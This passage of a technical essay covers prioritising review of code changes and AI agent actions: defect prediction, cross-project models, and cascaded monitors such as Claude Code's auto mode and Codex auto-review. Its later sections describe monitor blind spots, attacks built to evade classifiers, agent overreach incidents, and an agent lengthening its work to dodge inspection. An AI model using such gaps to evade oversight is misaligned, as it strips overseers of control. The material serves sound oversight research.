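Change A now scores 0.5 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.005 per line and moves from fifth place to first, ahead of C at 0.003. Any severity above six would have put A first.

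But A still doesn't fit into 400 lines. The reviewer could skip it and read C, B and E as before, preventing 0.37 ordinary faults' worth of harm on average but leaving A's expected harm of 5 in place. Reading the first 400 lines of A is probably better. If this had even an 8% chance of revealing A's fault when there is one, it would prevent 0.40 on average. The reviewer could also ask the author to split A into smaller changes, or hold it back until somebody has time to read all of it.

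Whether to find the extra time depends on what a missed fault costs compared with reading. Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2020), in *Static source code metrics and static analysis warnings*, use a cost model for this. Let $K$ be the cost of a missed bug, measured in lines of reading. Reading only the files that a model flags saves money if

$$\frac{\text{lines in flagged files}}{\text{bugs found}} < K < \frac{\text{lines in other files}}{\text{bugs missed}}.$$

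If $K$ is below this range, bugs do so little harm that it would be better to read nothing, and if $K$ is above it, they do so much harm that it would be better to read everything.

In the original example, where all faults are equally bad, reading C, B and E gives a range from 170/0.37 ≈ 460 to 1,830/0.90 ≈ 2,030 lines. Suppose an ordinary fault is as bad as having to read 500 lines. A fault in A is then as bad as having to read 5,000 lines, and skipping A has an expected loss equivalent to 2,500. Inspecting A means reading only 1,000 lines, so the reviewer should ask for a bigger budget.

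Severity is usually a guess, and a tenfold error can reverse the ranking. Leaving severity out is also a guess, because it assumes that a typo in a help page is as bad as a fault in the payment code.

### Trained models against simple sorting

A reviewer who read the shortest changes first would start with E, C and B, the same three changes that the density ranking selects. Choosing them this way requires no probabilities, labels or training.

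In *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (2016), Yang and colleagues reported that simple sorting often beats trained models. They took the six open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues had studied and ranked the changes by each of twelve standard features, lowest values first. The most successful ranking started with changes to the shortest files. The main model they compared it with was a regression by Kamei and colleagues that predicts defect density directly. Among changes made later than the training data, a reviewer who read 20% of the lines would find 43% of the faulty changes by following the file-length ranking and 31% by following the regression.

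Fu and Menzies repeated the experiment with the original code and got practically the same numbers. But Yang and colleagues had averaged over the six projects, and the simple rankings looked worse when each project was considered separately. On most projects, about half of the twelve simple rankings had lower recall than the best trained model, and a team with a new project wouldn't know in advance which ranking to use. None of the twelve had better precision than the best trained model on any project.

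Fu and Menzies then built a method called OneWay, which uses past labels only to choose one of the twelve rankings. It found 42% of the faulty changes on average, but only 19% of the changes it selected were faulty, compared with 46% for a random forest (a model made of many decision trees). They say their paper refutes the 2016 result. That seems too strong, because sorting by file length did as well as OneWay on average and needs no labels. But Yang and colleagues knew file length was the best of the twelve only because they had tried all of them on these projects.

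Huang, Xia and Lo gave the most useful reply, which explains where the high recall comes from, in a conference paper, *Supervised vs Unsupervised Models* (2017), and a longer journal version, *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (2018). Most changes in these projects are tiny and a few are enormous. The largest in the email program Columba has about 87,000 lines, or 13% of all the lines changed in the project's recorded history. A reviewer following a ranking that avoids the largest changes can therefore inspect a huge number of small ones within 20% of the lines. Sorting by file length selected 2.3 times as many changes as the regression did, but found only about 39% more faulty ones.

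Many of those small changes were false alarms. The reviewer would have read 53 clean changes on average before the first faulty one, and 137 in Mozilla. The 2017 paper gave higher numbers because a programming error extended the count to the second faulty change. Huang and colleagues cite a survey in which most developers said they wouldn't accept a tool whose first ten suggestions were all wrong.

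They also propose a ranking of their own, CBS+, short for "classify before sorting". A logistic regression first divides the changes into those with a fault probability of at least 0.5 and the rest. The reviewer reads the likely faulty group in order of probability per line, and moves on to the other group only if there is budget left. The averages over the six projects at 20% of lines were:

| Ranking | Faulty changes found | Precision | Share of all changes read | Initial false alarms |
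|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on density | 31% | 20% | 33% | 1 |
| Shortest files first | 43% | 16% | 60% | 53 |
| Shortest changes first | 66% | 17% | 86% | 68 |
| Probability per line | 65% | 18% | 81% | 1 |
| CBS+ | 47% | 28% | 33% | 1 |

CBS+ is better than shortest files first in every column. In the two rows above it, ranking by probability per line, which the formula recommends, found no more faulty changes than sorting by length alone. Changes range from a single line to tens of thousands, while the probabilities vary much less, so dividing probability by length produces an order that depends almost entirely on length. The trained model did help at the start of the list, where it cut the initial false alarms from 68 to 1.

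These two rankings found the largest number of faulty changes, but Huang and colleagues reject both as impractical because a reviewer would have to open more than 80% of all changes. The threshold in CBS+ lowers recall somewhat but leaves the reviewer fewer changes to open. In the six-change example, a threshold of 0.15 would move E from third place to fifth. The reviewer would then read only C and B, and find 0.35 faulty changes on average instead of 0.37.

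The dispute also exposed a weakness of Popt. Sorting by file length scored 0.71 on it and CBS+ scored 0.65, but when Huang and colleagues counted only the first 20% of lines, CBS+ scored 0.43 and sorting by file length scored 0.33. The full version of Popt also counts how a ranking orders the other 80% of the lines, which a reviewer with time for only 20% will never read.

Bludau and Pretschner later found much the same pattern with a larger set of features. Simple sorting had about the same recall as trained models, but the trained models did much better on initial false alarms and F1. CBS+ with the extra features gave the best results. Simple sorting is therefore a good baseline, and a team should check that its risk model beats this baseline before paying for labels and training.

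### Why lines are a poor measure of effort

Everything so far assumes that a given number of lines takes the same time to read however the lines are divided into changes. Huang and colleagues asked 54 developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies to compare 30 changes with 10 larger ones, where each set totaled 300 lines. Sixty-nine percent expected the 30 changes to take substantially longer, because they would have to open and close files, switch between completely different functions and look at the code around each change. Another 20% expected the 10 larger changes to take longer, because big changes are harder to understand. Only 11% agreed with the standard metrics' assumption that both sets would take the same time. These are opinions, and nobody timed the work.

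A simple correction is to add a fixed amount of time for every item. If opening a new change takes as long as reading 100 lines, then E counts as 120 lines instead of 20 and drops from third place to last. Changes C and B tie for first, at 0.001 per line. This correction makes a ranking much less biased towards tiny items, and a team could estimate the fixed time from its own review times.

Length can also overstate effort. Huang and colleagues note that some changes with thousands of lines only add the same copyright notice to many files.

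Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca (2025) show in *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics* how much scores depend on the measure of effort. They compared lines of code with McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate paths through a piece of code. They argue mathematically that two measures give the same scores at every budget only if a reviewer gets through the same number of modules with either one. This is possible only if the ratio between the measures is the same for every module, in which case they are the same measure.

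They then scored the same models on old NASA projects, measuring effort in lines and in complexity. In one project, ranking by probability and spending 20% of the effort found 12% of the faulty modules when effort was measured in lines, which is worse than reading in random order, and 39% when it was measured in complexity. Ranking by probability per line reduced this gap, but other projects still had large gaps in both directions. The share of faulty modules found (NPofB20) went from 33% to 51% in one project and from 59% to 49% in another.

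Lavazza and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics are "size-aware, rather than effort-aware". Their experiment has no data on how long anyone took to read the code, so it doesn't show that complexity is the better measure. But the gap between 12% and 39% is bigger than most of the differences between models that researchers have argued about.

### Ranking work that arrives one item at a time

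The tests in the dispute also gave the reviewer an unrealistic advantage by ranking two months of changes together. In practice, changes arrive one by one, and a reviewer can't leave one waiting for weeks to see whether a riskier one comes in. Çarka and colleagues suspect that effort-aware metrics make little sense for models that score each change as a developer submits it.

In *Rethinking Effort Awareness*, Bludau and Pretschner (2024) argue that evaluations which ignore time overstate how useful the models are. They measure how much reading a team can skip while still reviewing 95% of the faulty changes. On average, the models could correctly skip 46% of the clean changes, but this saved only 20% of the avoidable effort. The skipped changes must therefore have been shorter than average, which makes sense because short changes tend to get low risk scores. A 20% saving is useful, but much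 less impressive than finding half of the faulty changes in a fifth of the lines.

When work arrives one item at a time, a team can turn the density ranking into a cut-off. If last month's review time ran out at a score of 0.001 per line, the reviewer reads every new change that scores at least that much. In the example, this selects C, B and E in whatever order they arrive. The team has to raise the cut-off when more work comes in, or the reviewer will run out of time.

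For agents, the choice between a cut-off and a ranking depends on what the overseer is inspecting. A monitor that blocks dangerous shell commands needs a cut-off because it has to decide before each command runs. Transcripts of finished runs can wait until the end of the day, when an overseer can rank them together.

### Tokens, minutes and context

Researchers measure effort in lines mainly because version histories record them. For an agent's work, the right unit depends on who reads it. If the reader is a model, tokens are the natural unit, because the cost of reading is roughly proportional to their number and a program can count them in advance.

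If the reader is a person, reading time should be measured in minutes. A transcript of 200,000 tokens contains very roughly 150,000 words, which would take ten hours to read in full at 250 words a minute. People skim command output and search for key events instead of reading everything, so the real time depends on how well the transcript is organised and on the tools they have. Records of how long earlier inspections took are probably the best source of estimates. For code changes, forecasts of review effort like those of Dao and colleagues could also be used if they predicted minutes instead of comments.

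Measuring reading time in tokens can give a different ranking from measuring it in minutes of a person's time. A person can often dismiss a long log of test results in a minute, even though it uses many tokens. A one-line change to an access rule uses very few, but a person may need half an hour to work out who can now open what. An overseer who uses both AI and human reviewers therefore needs two rankings.

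The biggest difference from code changes is the context that a reader needs to understand a single action. Take a made-up case with two items:

- a shell command that deletes a folder, which takes 500 tokens to read with its output and has a 0.1% chance of being harmful
- a whole transcript from another run, with 200,000 tokens and a 5% chance of containing harm

The command scores 2 per million tokens, eight times the transcript's 0.25. But a reviewer can't judge a deletion without knowing what the user asked for and what was in the folder. If finding this out means reading 20,000 tokens of the earlier transcript, the command's score drops to 0.05, a fifth of the transcript's. Leaving out the context would also make the inspection worse, since a step like the email sign-up in the PyPI incident looks harmless by itself.

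Several actions from one run can share the same context, so ten such commands would need 25,000 tokens in total instead of 205,000. Together they would score 0.4, again higher than the transcript. It therefore makes sense to inspect suspicious actions from the same run together, even if an action from another run has a slightly higher score of its own.

Even with the context included, dividing by length can push long transcripts to the bottom. Suppose that short runs have 20,000 tokens and a 1% chance of harm, while a day-long run has two million tokens and a 20% chance. The short runs score 0.5 per million tokens and the long one scores 0.1. In the time it takes to read the long transcript, the overseer could read a hundred short ones and expect to find one harmful run instead of 0.2. If new short runs keep arriving, nobody will ever read the long one, although it is twenty times as likely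 to contain harm as each short one.

This is the right decision if all harm is equally bad. But an agent that works for a day has more chances to do serious damage than one that works for ten minutes, and the runs behind Anthropic's four confirmed breaches were all long. In the example, the long run moves to the top if its harm is more than five times as bad. An overseer who leaves out severity wouldn't move it up, and would also collect no labels for long runs, so the risk model couldn't learn how dangerous they are. An agent that knew the ranking could make its work longer on purpose to avoid inspection.

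One solution is to reserve part of the inspection budget for long transcripts and rank them only against each other. Another is to make them quicker to read, as Luo and colleagues did by condensing each transcript into a list of questions. If a summary cuts the two million tokens to 100,000 and halves the chance of noticing the harm, the long run's score rises from 0.1 to 1, twice the score of the short runs.

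## Why risk models fail on new projects and new agents

Dividing risk by reading time only helps if the risk estimates are roughly right. A defect model gets its estimates from a project's past bugs, and a new project has none. One workaround is cross-project prediction, where a team trains a model on one project's history and uses it to score another project's code. Teams that deploy agents face a similar problem when they switch to a new AI model or give an agent a new tool.

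### 622 attempts to borrow a model

The best-known test of this shortcut is *Cross-project defect prediction* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009), which covered 12 large systems: the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer, seven other Microsoft products, the programming tool Eclipse, and two Apache Software Foundation projects. The features measured how much of the code had recently changed, how complex it was and how many bugs had turned up before release, all relative to its size. Several systems had more than one version, which gave 622 ways to train a model on one dataset and test it on another.

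A pair counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 75%. Only 21 pairs passed, or 3.4%.

A model trained on one product can fail even on a similar one. A model trained on Firefox found 88% of the faulty parts of Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76%, but a model trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of the faulty parts of Firefox. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that predictions between projects in the same domain, such as two browsers, had higher accuracy but no better precision or recall. A team therefore can't find a suitable project to train on just by looking for a similar product.

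The 3.4% figure makes borrowed models look somewhat worse than they are, because the bar was high. In a talk about the study, Zimmermann listed results for six kinds of model that predicted faults in the same project they had learned from, and only two had both precision and recall above 75%. But a recall of 4% is far below that bar and needs another explanation.

### Why the estimates don't carry over

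At least four things can differ between projects, and some do more damage than others.

One is the typical size of the features. The made-up logistic regression from earlier adds 0.3 to a change's total for each doubling of the lines added. Suppose it was trained on one team's changes, which typically add 16 lines, and then used by a team whose changes typically add 256. A typical change that isn't a bug fix would get a risk of 35% instead of 14%, just because the second team submits its work in bigger batches. A reviewer with a fixed cut-off would get far too many flags. The model could still rank the changes well, and a common fix is to rescale the features so that a typical change has the same feature values in both projects.

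The link between features and faults can also differ between projects. Large changes might be risky in one project because people write them in a hurry, and safe in another because a program generates most of them. A model trained on the first project would then also rank the second project's changes in the wrong order, and rescaling would not fix that. *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction* (Turhan, Menzies and colleagues, 2009) describes a search for the best two or three features in each of eight NASA projects, in which no feature was among the best in more than three projects. Some of this variation is noise, because many of the features measure nearly the same thing and a small change in the data can alter which one is selected.

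Projects also label bugs differently. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, checked 1,880 bug reports from the cloud software OpenStack by hand. About 29% weren't bugs in the product but other issues, such as requests to tidy the code or faults in test files. Another 11% were real bugs that no change in the project had caused, for example because an outside service had changed. The automatic labelling had attributed all of these reports to changes in the project. A project with stricter rules for bug reports would produce different labels for the same code, and a model borrowed from another project still reflects that project's labelling practices.

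The last difference is the base rate. Sun, Li and Sun (2018), in *An empirical study of public data quality problems*, list the share of faulty classes (units of Java code) in 65 releases of 32 projects. It ranges from 2% to 99%. In four successive releases of one project, Xalan, it went from 15% to 99%. If faulty and clean code look the same in both projects and only the base rate changes from $b_{old}$ to $b_{new}$, a team can correct each probability $p$ with

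$$\frac{p_{new}}{1-p_{new}} = \frac{p_{old}}{1-p_{old}} \times \frac{b_{new}/(1-b_{new})}{b_{old}/(1-b_{old})}.$$

A change with a 50% risk of being faulty in a project where 20% of changes are faulty would have a 17% risk in a project where 5% are. Correcting for this difference never affects which of two changes is riskier.

Precision depends on the base rate, so this difference alone can decide whether a model passes a test like the one in 2009. A model with 80% recall and a 20% false alarm rate would pass if half the items were faulty, but if a tenth were faulty, its precision would be 31% and it would fail.

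### Borrowing only similar examples

Turhan and colleagues suspected that other projects' data contained many irrelevant examples. For each of seven NASA projects, they trained one model on the other six projects and another on 90% of the project's own modules (small units of code). Training on other projects' data raised the median recall from 75% to 97%, but it also raised the median false alarm rate from 29% to 64%. They showed these results to five groups of users, and none would accept so many false alarms.

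They then filtered the training data. For each module that needed a score, they selected the ten modules in the other projects with the most similar features, and they trained the model only on the selected modules. The table below gives the medians for software that controls a spacecraft instrument, where 9.8% of the modules were faulty. The precision figures follow from the other two columns and this base rate.

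| Training data | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All modules from the other six projects | 98% | 91% | 10.5% |
| Only similar modules from those projects | 82% | 44% | 16.9% |
| The project's own modules | 80% | 33% | 20.9% |

The unfiltered model was practically useless here because it flagged 92% of all modules, and a flagged module was hardly more likely to be faulty than a random one. The filter recovered more than half of the lost precision without using any labels from the new project. However, the filtered model never clearly beat the model trained on local data. It had more false alarms on three of the seven projects and lower recall on the other four.

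On most of the projects, a model trained on 100 local modules did as well as one trained on more, so Turhan and colleagues recommend starting with filtered data from elsewhere and switching to local data after a few months. They drew the 100 modules at random from finished projects, so the first 100 modules of a new project might be less representative.

### Borrowed models judged by cost

A reviewer with a fixed amount of time needs only a good ranking, not a good cut-off. Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu (2012), in *Recalling the “imprecision” of cross-project defect prediction*, similarly argued that models trained on other projects are better than they look. They were often about as good as models trained on the project itself, judged by how many faults a reviewer finds for a given amount of reading.

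Later comparisons were less encouraging. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski, in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, replicated 24 published methods on five collections of data. The best method simply rescaled the features. The methods seldom reached 75% on precision, recall and accuracy at once. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, then compared 26 methods by cost, assuming that a missed fault costs 15 times as much as a needless review. On average, reviewing all the code cost less than following any of the methods. A method's performance on cost was also unrelated to its performance on the usual measures, such as AUC.

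The first of these results is weaker evidence about the methods than it seems. Under the assumptions used there, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above one in 16, and 34% of the classes in one collection and 17% in the other were faulty. Reading everything was therefore bound to do well. It would make no sense to read every agent action if only one in 10,000 were harmful.

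Herbold's other test, where the reviewer reads only 20% of the code, is closer to an overseer's situation. Reading the shortest classes first found 34% of the faults in one collection and 32% in the other, and no method did significantly better. Nine methods tied with it, but only because they gave nearly every class the same score and Herbold broke ties by length. Herbold also put the trained models at a disadvantage by ranking classes by score without dividing by length. Çarka and colleagues showed that dividing by length makes a big difference at this budget.

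Better methods may exist. In *Understanding the Automated Parameter Optimization on Transfer Learning for CPDP*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2020) tested 62 combinations of techniques on 20 projects. Automatic tuning substantially improved 77% of the combinations, and some that nobody had published did at least as well as the best-known ones. But they measured AUC, which Herbold found to be a poor guide to cost.

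Flaws in the data explain some of the failures. Sun and colleagues examined the most widely used public collection and found classes with identical features but opposite labels in 28 of the 65 releases. In the worst release, 56% of the classes had this problem. No model that uses only those features can label both classes in such a pair correctly. Different releases of the same project also shared many identical classes, so a model trained on an old release and tested on a new one is partly tested on examples it has already seen. Removing the duplicates and contradictions changed the results considerably on most of the affected datasets. The worst cases were in commercial projects, which Herbold had left out for other reasons.

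Filtering and rescaling therefore seem worth doing when a team has no labels, since they take almost no effort and reduce false alarms. There is much less evidence that a model trained on other projects finds more faults per hour of reading than sorting by length does.

### Models that go stale

A model can also fail on the project it was trained on. In *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, McIntosh and Kamei (2018) studied 37,524 changes to OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They found that their models got considerably worse within a year of training, and they recommend retraining on data from the last three months.

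Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues repeated the OpenStack part of McIntosh and Kamei's study after removing the bugs that no change in the project had caused. Their models lost 8 to 19 AUC points after a year, while the original models had lost 3 to 34. Bad labels had apparently caused some of the instability.

Even the smaller loss overstates the effect of ageing, because it compares a model's score on its own training data with its score a year later. The five quarterly models with a full year of later data had an average AUC of 0.81 on their training data, 0.71 in the next quarter and 0.67 after a year. Most of the drop appeared as soon as the models were tested on new changes, so it was not due to ageing. In the last three quarters of the data, a year-old model scored only about two points lower than one from the previous quarter.

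Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021), in *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, reproduced McIntosh and Kamei's results on the original data, but found no loss of predictive performance over time in four other projects: Mozilla, the database PostgreSQL and two parts of Eclipse. They used a different kind of model for these, which may explain some of the difference. The importance of individual features still fluctuated, and they recommend regular retraining anyway.

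Frequent retraining also relies on recent changes, and faulty changes are labelled clean until they are repaired. Such studies can hide this problem because they label the whole history in hindsight. If repairs typically take about three months, as in Patel and colleagues' data, a team that retrains on the last three months of changes will have labelled more than half of the faulty ones as clean.

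### New models, tools, tasks and organisations

Unlike the earlier studies in this section, Dao and colleagues studied AI agents. Their model for predicting review effort did almost as well on an agent it hadn't trained on, but clearly worse in unfamiliar projects. For review effort, at least, a new project seems to hurt predictions more than a new agent does.

There is also some reason to expect agents to make honest mistakes in the same places people do. Patel and colleagues found that AI models often repeat the bugs that people introduced in the same tasks. If the difficulty lies in the task, a risk model that learned where people make mistakes should be somewhat useful for agents too.

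Overreach and concealment probably depend more on the particular model. For example, almost all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved unreleased versions. A risk model trained on those incidents would probably have overestimated how often the released version caused serious harm, and might have relied on the wrong signs.

The rest is analogy with code written by people. The examples in the table are made up:

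| New element | Likely problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The link between features and harm changes | The old version made mistakes in long runs; the new one handles them well but takes liberties with credentials |
| Tool | The risk model has no feature for it | An agent that only edited files can now send payments |
| Kind of task | The features have different typical values | An agent starts cleaning up old databases, where hundreds of deletions are normal |
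| Organisation | Labels and base rates differ | Users at one firm refuse any command they don't recognise, while users at another approve everything |

A new tool may be the most dangerous of these. In a logistic regression with one feature for each known tool, an unknown tool adds nothing to the total, so the model treats a payment made with it as if no tool were involved. The score looks normal, so the overseer gets no warning. Defect prediction has a similar problem when two projects record different features. Turhan and colleagues could use only 17 of the 29 features in their Turkish projects when they borrowed data from NASA. Nam, Fu and colleagues developed a method for such mismatched projects in *Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2017). For an agent, it is safer to give any unknown tool a high risk by hand until there is some evidence about it.

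A new model version is easier to miss than a new tool, because a vendor can replace the model behind an account without any visible change in the team's set-up. The team should therefore record, with each item's risk score, which model version produced the item.

### Repairs and their costs

The most reliable fix is to draw a small random sample of items from the new project or agent and label them by careful reading. For ordinary bugs, this takes little time. If 10% of changes are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain about ten faulty ones, and reading all 100 at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours. Turhan and colleagues' results suggest that a sample of this size can be enough to train a simple model.

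The same method doesn't work for rare harm. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer has to read about 10,000 actions to find ten harmful ones, which takes 833 hours. A team could use more common events as labels, such as users refusing a command, but the model would then predict refusals rather than harm. Hand-written rules are probably still better for the rarest and worst actions.

Changing the cut-off takes much less work and needs no labels. If a new agent's work makes the share of flagged items jump from 10% to 30%, the overseer can raise the cut-off until the flagged items fit the available review time. This limits the reading but doesn't improve the ranking. It can also hide a real increase in risk, since the new agent may be three times as risky. Reading a few dozen of the extra flagged items first would help show whether it is. If the same share of them is harmful as among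 earlier flagged items, the overseer needs more review time rather than a higher cut-off.

A trial period means reading most or all of the early work from each new source, whatever its scores. Meta has a track-record rule for automated sources of code changes. The trial provides local labels as well as protection, but it takes up reading time when a team hopes to save some by adopting a better agent. It can also easily miss rare harm. An agent that does something harmful once in 1,000 actions has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-action trial without causing harm. A short trial can justify less reading of routine edits, but not of payments or deletions.

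A risk model should have an expiry date. For code written by people, three months is a cautious choice, since some models lost little accuracy in a year. For agents, it makes more sense for the risk model to expire when the AI model, its tools or its permissions change, or on a set date if nothing changes sooner. The team will then have no trusted score until new labels arrive. In the meantime, it can keep the old model running for comparison and choose what to inspect by simple rules, such as always inspecting irreversible actions and any use of credentials.

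## Cheap filters before expensive review

Rules like "always inspect deletions" cost almost nothing to run, so an overseer can apply them to every action an agent takes. A large model that reasons about each action costs much more, and a person's time costs more still. A cascade runs these monitors from cheapest to most expensive, and each one selects the actions that the next will review. A full cascade for agent actions might consist of fixed rules, a fast model, a slower model and finally a person.

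Cascades also work on finished transcripts. The trade site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a model at OpenAI checked tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months and raised about 1,000 moderately serious alerts, which went to safety and security staff. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests.

### The first filter sets the ceiling

A well-known early cascade, described in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), found faces in photographs. It searched a huge number of small patches in each image, almost none of which contained a face. The first stage measured only two features and could be set to keep every face while discarding half of the other patches. Later, slower stages checked only the remaining patches.

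A harmful item reaches the end of a cascade only if every stage passes it on. Suppose stage $i$ passes on a share $d_i$ of the harmful items that reach it and a share $f_i$ of the harmless ones. With $K$ stages, the overall recall $D$ and false alarm rate $F$ are

$$D = d_1 d_2 \cdots d_K, \qquad F = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_K.$$

If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the cascade keeps about 90% of them overall. If each stage also lets through 30% of the other image patches, only about six in a million survive all ten. Cascades work so well when harm is rare because false alarms fall much faster than recall. In one test, a cascade of ten small classifiers was about as accurate as a single large one and nearly ten times as fast.

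No $d_i$ can be above 1, so recall can't rise from one stage to the next. If the first rules forward 80% of harmful actions, the whole system can't catch more than 80%, however good the later readers are. Anthropic's early scan for security breaches missed one in this way.

Each rate in the formula applies to the items that reach its stage. Two monitors that each catch 90% of harmful actions when tested separately catch 81% in sequence if their misses are unrelated, but 90% if they miss the same ones.

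Rules that drop items put a ceiling on recall, but a rule that raises an alarm by itself, whatever the models conclude, can only add to recall. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, a model with the full transcripts missed 12 of 27 safety violations that fixed checks on the agents' tool calls had caught, and it sometimes rationalised what the agent had done. This is some evidence that such rules are worth having, but the comparison leaves out violations that the fixed checks missed, so it doesn't show that rules are better overall.

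The cost of a cascade depends on how much each stage passes on. If $c_i$ is the cost of stage $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of items it passes on, the average cost per item is

$$c_1 + p_1 c_2 + p_1 p_2 c_3 + \cdots$$

In *StepShield* (2026), fixed rules that cost almost nothing to run handled 74.2% of agents' steps. Only the uncertain 25.8% went to a model, which cut the cost of using the model by about 74%.

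Sending the items a cheap monitor is uncertain about to an expensive one wastes money if the expensive monitor is just as unsure about them. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model to predict how much the expensive check would improve on the cheap one. On four safety datasets, this worked better than sending on the uncertain items over much of the range of budgets tested.

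### Auto mode, stage by stage

Claude Code's auto mode is a cascade that normally has no human reviewer at the end. Its first filter is a set of fixed rules that exempt reads, searches and project edits. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because a Python script can do almost anything.

The classifier handles everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's exact tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, which is roughly how the monitors that read the model's reasoning failed in the PyPI incident. An attacker's planted instructions would arrive in command output, so a separate probe scans it and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

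Anthropic also tried other inputs. Adding the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions users had plainly asked for. The chosen input has a drawback too. If an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

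The classifier runs in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage gets the same input and reasons before deciding.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

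The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but misses on real overreach rise from three or four cases to nine. The second stage can only release actions, so it cannot reduce misses. How much it increases them in general is much less certain, because there are only 52 cases.

The real miss rate could also be higher than 17%, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. The test therefore leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

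In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a code change under review) hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

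The earlier example of a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, used the rates for both stages together. Split by stage, it looks like this:

| Stage | Actions it reads | Dangerous actions flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% |
| Second | 85,085 | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% |

The second stage clears about 81,000 false alarms but lets ten additional dangerous actions through. At five minutes per flag, it would cut human review from about 7,100 hours to 340.

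Auto mode avoids even the 340 hours, because it tells the agent why it blocked an action and the agent tries another approach. Most of the 4,000 false blocks therefore lead to one retry each, so a precision of 2% is tolerable. Auto mode calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The figure of 83 caught actions holds only if every dangerous action reaches the classifier. If 20 of the 100 were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier, only 80 would reach it, and at the same rates it would catch about 66. Such edits can be common. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), found that they made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something.

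OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar system with a different first filter. Its commands run in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach, and a second agent reviews only requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system isn't a defence against a scheming model, which could do harm inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look ordinary.

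Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports further tests, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Among attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures aren't comparable with the 17% for real overreach, because the attacks were designed to get past the classifier.

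Anthropic has also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. In a separate study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands.

The added context is facts about the surroundings, which are harder for an agent to slant than its own explanations. So the classifier can use more information without reading the agent's argument for approval.

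### A gate that learns what to skip

Auto mode's first filter is a short list of safe kinds of action. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), of Purdue University, tried to learn a more selective filter from examples in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. They put a "gate" of fixed rules in front of an AI auditor. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command that contains a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule fires, the auditor reads the task and the agent's recent steps, and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the whole run.

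A second AI model wrote the rules. It started from a single rule that sent every action with outside effects to the auditor, and then revised both the rules and the auditor's instructions after seeing their mistakes. A revision survived only if it raised

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} - \lambda\,\frac{C}{C_0},$$

where TPR is the recall, FPR is the false alarm rate, $C$ is the average number of tokens spent on auditing a run, and $C_0$ is that number at the start. With $\lambda = 0.1$, halving the starting cost is worth five percentage points of recall. After five rounds, $J$ on the tuning data was 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3 = 0.83, up from 0.325.

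This formula weights recall and the false-alarm rate equally, which makes sense when about half of the runs are harmful, as in this experiment. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, catching one more harmful run would offset about 1,000 more false alarms in $J$. A team whose agents rarely cause harm should weight misses and false alarms by how bad each is for that team.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on published transcripts of four older models doing office tasks, some of which had gone wrong. The final test had 81 harmful and 68 harmless runs:

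| Method | Recall | False alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

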